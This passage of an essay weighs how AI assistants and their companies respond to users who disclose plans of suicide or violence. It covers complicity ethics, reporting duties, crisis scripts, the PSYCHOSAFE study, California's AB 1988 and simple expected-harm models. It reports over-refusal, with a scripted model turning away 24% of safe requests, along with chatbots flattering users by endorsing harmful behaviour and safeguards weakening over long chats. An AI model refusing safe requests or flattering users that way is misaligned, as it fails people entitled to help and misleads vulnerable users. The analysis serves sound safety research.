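A second complaint is that refusing eases the company's conscience but protects nobody. Bernard Williams, a philosopher who defended personal integrity, imagined a chemist, George, who is offered a job making weapons and knows that a keener chemist will take it if he doesn't. If George refuses, he avoids taking part, but more weapons get made. The complaint is fair when an assistant refuses and ends the chat, since the user still has his plan and has lost someone to talk to. But unlike George, who could only take the job or turn it down, an assistant can decline a task and still try to change the outcome.

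Harm-reduction services are a more serious challenge, because they knowingly accept some involvement in harm. Staff at a needle exchange hand out clean syringes knowing that clients will use them to inject drugs. Lepora and Goodin open their book with a harder case. After a health talk in a country at war, a young soldier asked a doctor whether he should use a condom when committing rape. The doctor had no doubt that the soldier had a duty not to rape, but answered yes, because an infection or an unwanted pregnancy would make the crime worse for the victim.

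Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity, though wrong in itself, can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. The law can also leave room for such choices. Tomaszewski writes that the *Taamneh* ruling offers some reassurance to aid and peacebuilding groups that work where terrorists operate.

An assistant can judge its help by whether it reduces the harm without making the act more likely. Telling someone how to care for a self-inflicted wound easily passes this test. Telling a suicidal person how to die with less pain fails, because fear of pain may be holding them back. Advice on hurting an enemy less badly probably fails too, since it could persuade a hesitant attacker that the attack is acceptable. Unlike a chatbot, a needle exchange also has staff who can see their clients, offer them treatment and notice when one stops coming.

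The remaining objection is that a company could be complicit by keeping quiet even if its assistant did everything right in the conversation. Carter's failure to call for help was part of her crime, partly because she had sent Roy back into danger. By the same reasoning, a company has more reason to act if its assistant encouraged the user than if it only listened. But under *Tarasoff*, a therapist could be liable for failing to warn even without having encouraged anything.

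*Taamneh* points the other way, since the Court found no duty to cut off customers after learning that they were using a service for crime. There is also limited evidence that requiring therapists to warn discourages patients from confiding. Neither consideration is much use to a woman whose former partner has named her as a target and set a date. When a company's reviewers have read a credible threat against an identifiable person, staying silent leaves that person unprotected, and few others could change that. This is equally true if the assistant refused every request, because a refusal doesn't warn the victim.

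Suicide is different because the person in danger already knows about the danger. A report to the police can still save a life, but it may also be what the user feared when they chose to confide in a chatbot.

### When a harmful act may not be a wrong

Complicity means taking part in a wrong, and killing isn't always wrong. Suicide is not a crime in most countries, and many people would sooner call it a tragedy than a wrong. Melchert-Dinkel's behaviour was wrong because of what he did to the two people who trusted him. An assistant that helps a suicidal user to die likewise wrongs that user, who might have felt differently a week later.

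This reasoning applies less strongly to a dying person who has thought about ending their life for months. The Massachusetts judges said their ruling was not about conversations between a terminally ill adult and a doctor, relative or friend. Several countries and American states allow assisted dying under medical supervision. A patient in one of them who asks how to apply, or how to tell their children, has a lawful and considered purpose, and a crisis line number would be a poor answer. The assistant can explain the official process and its safeguards without discussing methods. However, it can't check a diagnosis, and a depressed 20-year-old could send the same message.

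A woman who writes that she will kill her husband if he attacks her again may be describing lawful self-defence. She needs help staying safe, such as finding somewhere to sleep tonight and getting a protection order, and treating her as a would-be murderer might stop her from asking for it.

Whether a woman who kills her husband acted in self-defence depends on the threat at that moment, not on what he deserves. An assistant can therefore take her fear seriously without agreeing that he ought to die. It also has only her account of him. Law360 describes a North Carolina lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a woman's delusions, including her belief that her husband was abusive. Advice about shelters and protection orders would have helped her if the abuse was real, and would have put nobody's life at risk if it was not.

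## How a response can withhold help and keep the person talking

An assistant can decline to write a man's farewell letter and ask what he wants his daughter to know. Training a model to do this reliably is harder than recommending it. Developers have tried general rules about unsafe requests, notes that carry a warning from one chat to the next, and scripts that set the order of a reply's parts.

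### Remembering what the user disclosed

A safe completion works only if the model recognises which part of a request is unsafe. A question that looks harmless may be dangerous if the user disclosed a harmful plan in an earlier chat.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries" to deal with this problem. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses the note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note and how long to take it into account.

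OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. It also designed the test conversations to be difficult, so the results don't show how often real users get an unsafe reply.

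In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a note could affect later chats. For example, if the model recorded a novelist's murder scene as a threat, it might treat the novelist with unexplained caution the next day. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, but that result is weak evidence about the few people whose notes are wrong.

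Anthropic relies more on general principles. It uses a constitution, published in January 2026, to train Claude. The constitution allows Claude to withhold information it would normally give if the user has shown a clear intention to do harm. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should point to emergency services or give basic safety information, regardless of instructions from the business deploying it. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. A separate classifier scans Claude's chats for signs of suicide or self-harm and triggers a banner with crisis resources when it finds them.

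### Scripts for a reply

Partnership on AI sorts companies' responses to suicidal users into six types. Their methods range from crisis-line referrals to "grounding" exercises, which draw a person's attention to what they can see, hear and touch. A model also needs guidance on which method to use and when. Goel and colleagues worked with clinicians to develop a protocol that gives the model three levels of concern to choose from.

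At the crisis level, when someone may be at serious and possibly imminent risk, the model follows six steps:

1. It says calmly that the message makes it concerned for the person's safety.
2. It acknowledges their distress in one or two sentences.
3. It tells them to call emergency services or go to the nearest emergency room if they might act.
4. It gives the number of the 988 crisis line and offers to help find local services.
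5. It encourages them to contact someone they trust who can be with them in person.
6. It asks whether they are safe now and can reach any of these people or services.

The whole reply should be no more than about 150 words. The model must not offer coping exercises or general advice, or try to talk the person out of their feelings.

At the elevated level, the model responds more specifically to what the person shared and asks directly about thoughts of ending their life. It mentions the crisis line and encourages contact with a trusted person or a professional. It may add a simple coping step and a practical suggestion or two. At the standard level, it offers empathy and practical help, and raises suicide only if the message calls for it. At every level, the model must never promise confidentiality or claim that it has alerted anyone.

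Models made far fewer faults with this protocol, though a model did the scoring. But the crisis script ends with a question and gives no instructions for handling the answer. If the person replies that they aren't safe and won't call anyone, the model can do little except repeat itself. It could instead borrow from the elevated level or start working through a safety plan. The ban on coping exercises may suit a small model that gives poor advice, but a more capable one could probably do more.

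*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-part script for refusing harmful requests: a clear but supportive refusal, a brief calming or self-help step, a referral, and a short supportive closing. The script covers suicide and self-harm, violence, weapons, sexual crimes and substance use. The calming step varies with the subject. For example, a reply to someone planning violence directs their attention to the consequences.

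The researchers tried two ways of getting Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to follow the script. They put detailed instructions in its prompt, and they separately fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples) to try to make the long prompt unnecessary. The table compares both versions with the ordinary model, which was told only to be a helpful assistant. The first three rows come from 500 prompts in the five subject areas, and the last two come from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs dangerous requests with safe ones that sound similar.

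| Measure | Ordinary model | Model with script in prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Referred to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Relevance of the reply (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Refused safe requests on XSTest | 12.4% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
| Refused unsafe requests on XSTest | 63.0% | 78.5% | 15.0% |

With the script in its prompt, the model wrote better refusals but also turned away about twice as many people who had asked for something safe. The fine-tuned model nearly always refused and gave a referral in the subjects it had trained on, but its replies were often generic, and some treated a victim or witness as the person planning the harm. Its training data had about 7,000 prompts but only 14 handwritten replies, which is probably why it learned a formula.

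The fine-tuned model also refused only 15% of the unsafe XSTest requests, but complied with none of the 403 harmful requests in another benchmark. A company would have trouble predicting when such a model would fail.

Another language model scored the first three measures. Its agreement with two human raters was moderate to substantial (kappa of 0.57 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). The script required the model to include a referral and psychological support, and the scoring rewarded both, so some of the improvement was built into the test. Barmina and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not evidence that users would be safer. They also tested only single replies.

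### Whether to stop the conversation

All of these designs depend on the assistant continuing to reply, but some companies and legislators doubt that it always should. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. Constantin reports that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite approach and directs Claude not to end a chat when the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

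California considered a bill, Assembly Bill 1988, that would make "companion chatbots" stop conversing with users after repeated threats of suicide or violence against others. Its definition of these chatbots was broad enough to include ChatGPT. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), an early version required a 20-minute pause if a user repeated or escalated a threat after the chatbot had responded supportively. The April version instead required a warning after the first threat. After a second threat within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop conversing until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do.

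The author, Gail Pellerin, got the bill through the Assembly, but cancelled three Senate committee hearings in June 2026. The last was listed as the final hearing, and the bill doesn't appear to have gone any further.

The bill's supporters had a serious case. Suicidal or violent urges can be intense but brief, and a chatbot that keeps discussing them may prolong them. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a study in which AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Users also trusted the flattering systems more and wanted to keep using them. A lonely person could therefore come to depend on a chatbot that makes their situation worse.

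Long conversations add to the danger because safeguards can weaken over time. Dukić and colleagues found that average risk rose over just ten replies, and some users exchange hundreds of messages. A company that can't keep its model safe for that long has a good reason to end the conversation.

The case for a pause seems stronger when the user is angry than when they are suicidal. Bushman's experiment suggests that dwelling on an insult can keep people angry, so someone who goes over a planned killing with an assistant every night might benefit if those conversations stopped. The bill's findings also cite research that pauses during crisis counselling reduce emotional intensity, but a counsellor who pauses is still there when the caller is ready to speak.

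The main argument against closing a chat comes from Elliot Taylor of ThroughLine, who says that doing so can leave the person without support and nobody else aware of the crisis. Taylor also told Reuters that people in distress reveal things online that they would be too embarrassed to tell a person, and that governments could increase the danger by pressing platforms to cut them off.

ThroughLine's own service suggests one alternative. When an AI system detects a possible crisis, it sends the user to ThroughLine, which matches them with an available helpline from a network of 1,600 in 180 countries. The company is also developing a tool for people who show signs of violent extremism. The tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to human services. In April 2026, Taylor had not yet decided whether it would alert the authorities about dangerous users. Henry Fraser,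 an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, said the tool's success might depend on follow-up and on the quality of the services it directs people to.

Dukić and colleagues want companies to build more options between a refusal and a ban. These would include calming the conversation and referring people who don't pose an imminent threat, passing worrying cases to staff, and having clear rules for reporting the most serious ones. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a step of this kind, saying it would soon let adult users choose a trusted contact who could be notified if the user seemed to need more support.

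Dependence on a chatbot is a reason both to end a conversation and to continue it. The British charity Samaritans warns in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that people can become unhealthily attached to chatbots, but also that they may suffer if a chatbot they are attached to suddenly disappears. The people with the strongest reason to use a chatbot less may therefore also be the most hurt by an abrupt ending.

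The April version of the Californian bill dealt with part of Taylor's objection, because a human would have known about the crisis. But the user would have had to wait indefinitely for that person. The Pulitzer Center describes an OpenAI review team that couldn't keep up with the messages it already had. The warning could also have backfired, because a user who learns that mentioning suicide again will silence the chatbot has a reason not to mention it. Users told Siddals and colleagues that safety messages had already taught them to censor themselves.

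An assistant's safeguards may weaken over hundreds of messages. A company could address this by moving a long conversation to a fresh session of the model that starts with only a safety summary. The new session would not contain the earlier messages, and the user would still get a reply. The company would need to test this, since users may be upset if the assistant seems to have forgotten them.

### Three conversations

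A man writes at midnight that he doesn't want to wake up tomorrow. He asks for nothing, so the assistant has nothing to refuse. It could reply:

> "That sounds like a terrible night, and I'm taking it seriously. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it, please call 988 or emergency services now. Is there anyone who could come and be with you?"

Asking him directly can't plant the idea, because he has already expressed it. The reply gives the number once and ends with a question about a person, which is easier for him to answer than "please seek help".

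If he says he has called the line before and won't do it again, the assistant shouldn't send the number again. It could ask what went wrong with the call and what helped him get through the last bad night. It could offer to help him write a text to his sister. If he has thought about how he would do it, the assistant can encourage him to put the means out of reach, ideally with someone's help. If he says he has already started to act, the reply should be very short and focus on getting emergency help.

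In the second conversation, a woman writes that she is going to kill her brother-in-law, Mark, because of what he did to her sister. The assistant could say:

> "I can hear how furious you are about what happened to your sister. I won't help you hurt Mark, and I don't want you to do it. Are you near him now? Could you go somewhere else for an hour?"

This response accepts her anger without agreeing about what Mark deserves. The assistant asks whether she is near him so it can suggest she move away, but it doesn't ask about his routine, because the answer might help her plan. If she keeps describing what he did, it can turn to what would protect her sister, such as a safe place to stay or a report to the police.

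A named target is also a reason for prompt human review. If the user gives a date or says she is on her way, the company should call the police, so the assistant should never promise to keep her secret. OpenAI's new rule makes most sense if she comes back night after night to rehearse the killing and the assistant can't change the subject. Even then, the assistant's last message should tell her how to reach a person.

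In the third conversation, a student told the assistant on Monday that they were planning to kill themselves. On Thursday they open a new chat and ask a practical question that would be harmless from almost anyone else. Without a safety summary, the assistant would probably answer it. With one, it could reply:

> "I'm not going to answer that, because on Monday you told me you were planning to kill yourself. Are you still thinking about it? If there's something you've thought of using, could a friend look after it for now?"

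Giving the real reason is better than pretending not to know the answer. It shows the student that the earlier conversation mattered and lets them discuss the plan openly again. Some users will be startled that a note exists, so the company should explain in advance that it keeps notes. If the student says the question is for an essay, the assistant can accept that this may be true and still decline, because delaying a real essay does little harm.

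### Comparing the harm

The choice between these responses depends on quantities that nobody has measured, but invented numbers can show which quantities matter most. Suppose 10,000 users say they intend harm and then ask for the means to carry it out, and 1% of them would act if the assistant ended the chat. Suppose also that operational help makes a user 50% more likely to act, and support makes a user 10% less likely to.

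expected acts = number of users × chance of acting × effect of help × effect of support

| Response | Calculation | Expected acts |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance, with sympathy | 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.5 × 0.9 | 135 |
| Withdrawal | 10,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 1 | 100 |
| Engagement that refuses the request | 10,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.9 | 90 |

With equal support, refusing the request beats complying whenever help makes an act more likely, however small the effect. The comparison between engagement and withdrawal is less secure, because it assumes that the model never gives in. If its safeguards eventually fail in some share of conversations and it supplies the help, the expected number of acts becomes:

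100 × effect of support × (1 + 0.5 × failure rate)

Engagement then stops being better than withdrawal once the failure rate passes a certain point:

| How much support lowers the chance of acting | Failure rate at which withdrawal does as well |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 2% | 4% |
| 0% | 0% |

If support has only a small effect, even a fairly reliable model can do more harm by continuing the conversation than by ending it. The effect may well be small, since the large study of caring letters to veterans found no effect on suicide attempts. A company that wants its assistant to keep talking should therefore measure how often its safeguards fail after hundreds of messages.

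Cutting users off may itself do harm, which would strengthen the case for engagement. If it made users 5% more likely to act, and support made them only 2% less likely, engagement would remain better until the failure rate reached about 14%.

Ending the chat would also be the better choice if it brought in a person quickly. Suppose a trained counsellor took over within minutes and lowered the chance of acting by 20%. Then 80 users would act, compared with 90 if the assistant kept talking. If the counsellor arrived the next morning, 100 or more might act. The speed of the handover could matter more than whether it legally counts as a pause.

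Dependence on the chatbot could undo this benefit over time. If another 200 of these users would act during the following year, and relying on the chatbot isolated users enough to raise that number by 5%, the ten extra acts would cancel out the ten that support had prevented at the start. An assistant can reduce this risk by trying in each conversation to get someone else in the person's life involved.

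### When to tell someone else

Reporting can be compared in the same way. Let p be the chance that the user will act, r the share of acts that a report would prevent, and c the harm of an unnecessary report as a fraction of the harm of a death. On these terms, a report does more good than harm when:

p × r > (1 − p) × c

Suppose a report to the police prevents half of the killings that would otherwise happen, and an unnecessary report does a thousandth as much harm as a death. The company should then report anyone whose chance of acting is above about 0.2%. A user who has a vague outburst might have a 0.01% chance of acting, and one who names a target and a date might have a 5% chance, so the company should report only the second. If reports also discouraged other people from disclosing, and this made each report do ten times as much harm, the threshold would rise to about 2%, which the second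 user would still exceed.

For a suicidal adult, the threshold should probably be higher. An unexpected police visit may frighten or humiliate them and stop them from confiding in anyone again. If unnecessary visits each did a fiftieth as much harm as a death, and necessary visits still prevented half of the deaths, the threshold would be about 4%. Below that, the company could contact someone the user has chosen, or offer to connect them with a counsellor.

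When the danger is imminent, the user is more likely to act and support has less time to work. If someone has already begun an attempt or is travelling to a target's home, the probability may be far above any of these thresholds. The company should then alert emergency services if it can, and the assistant should keep talking while help is on the way, because closing the chat would remove an opportunity to delay the person.

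Age matters mainly because a child usually has a responsible adult who can help. An alert to a parent is less drastic than a police visit. If an unnecessary alert did a tenth as much harm as an unnecessary visit, the threshold for suicidal users would fall from about 4% to 0.4%. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that a law signed in September requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm and limits how long minors can talk to chatbots.

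Dependence is also a greater worry at that age. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI boosts mental health safeguards for teens* describes a version of ChatGPT for under-18s that includes break reminders and should not encourage emotional dependence. A break is sensible during homework but badly timed just after a disclosure, so a time limit should wait until the teenager has reached someone.

If a girl says she wants to die because her father hits her, alerting him could put her in more danger, and the low threshold for alerting parents would no longer make sense. The company would need to reach another adult, such as a child-protection worker. OpenAI says it gives parents only the information they need to keep a teenager safe, but even telling this girl's father that she had talked to ChatGPT about suicide could be too much.
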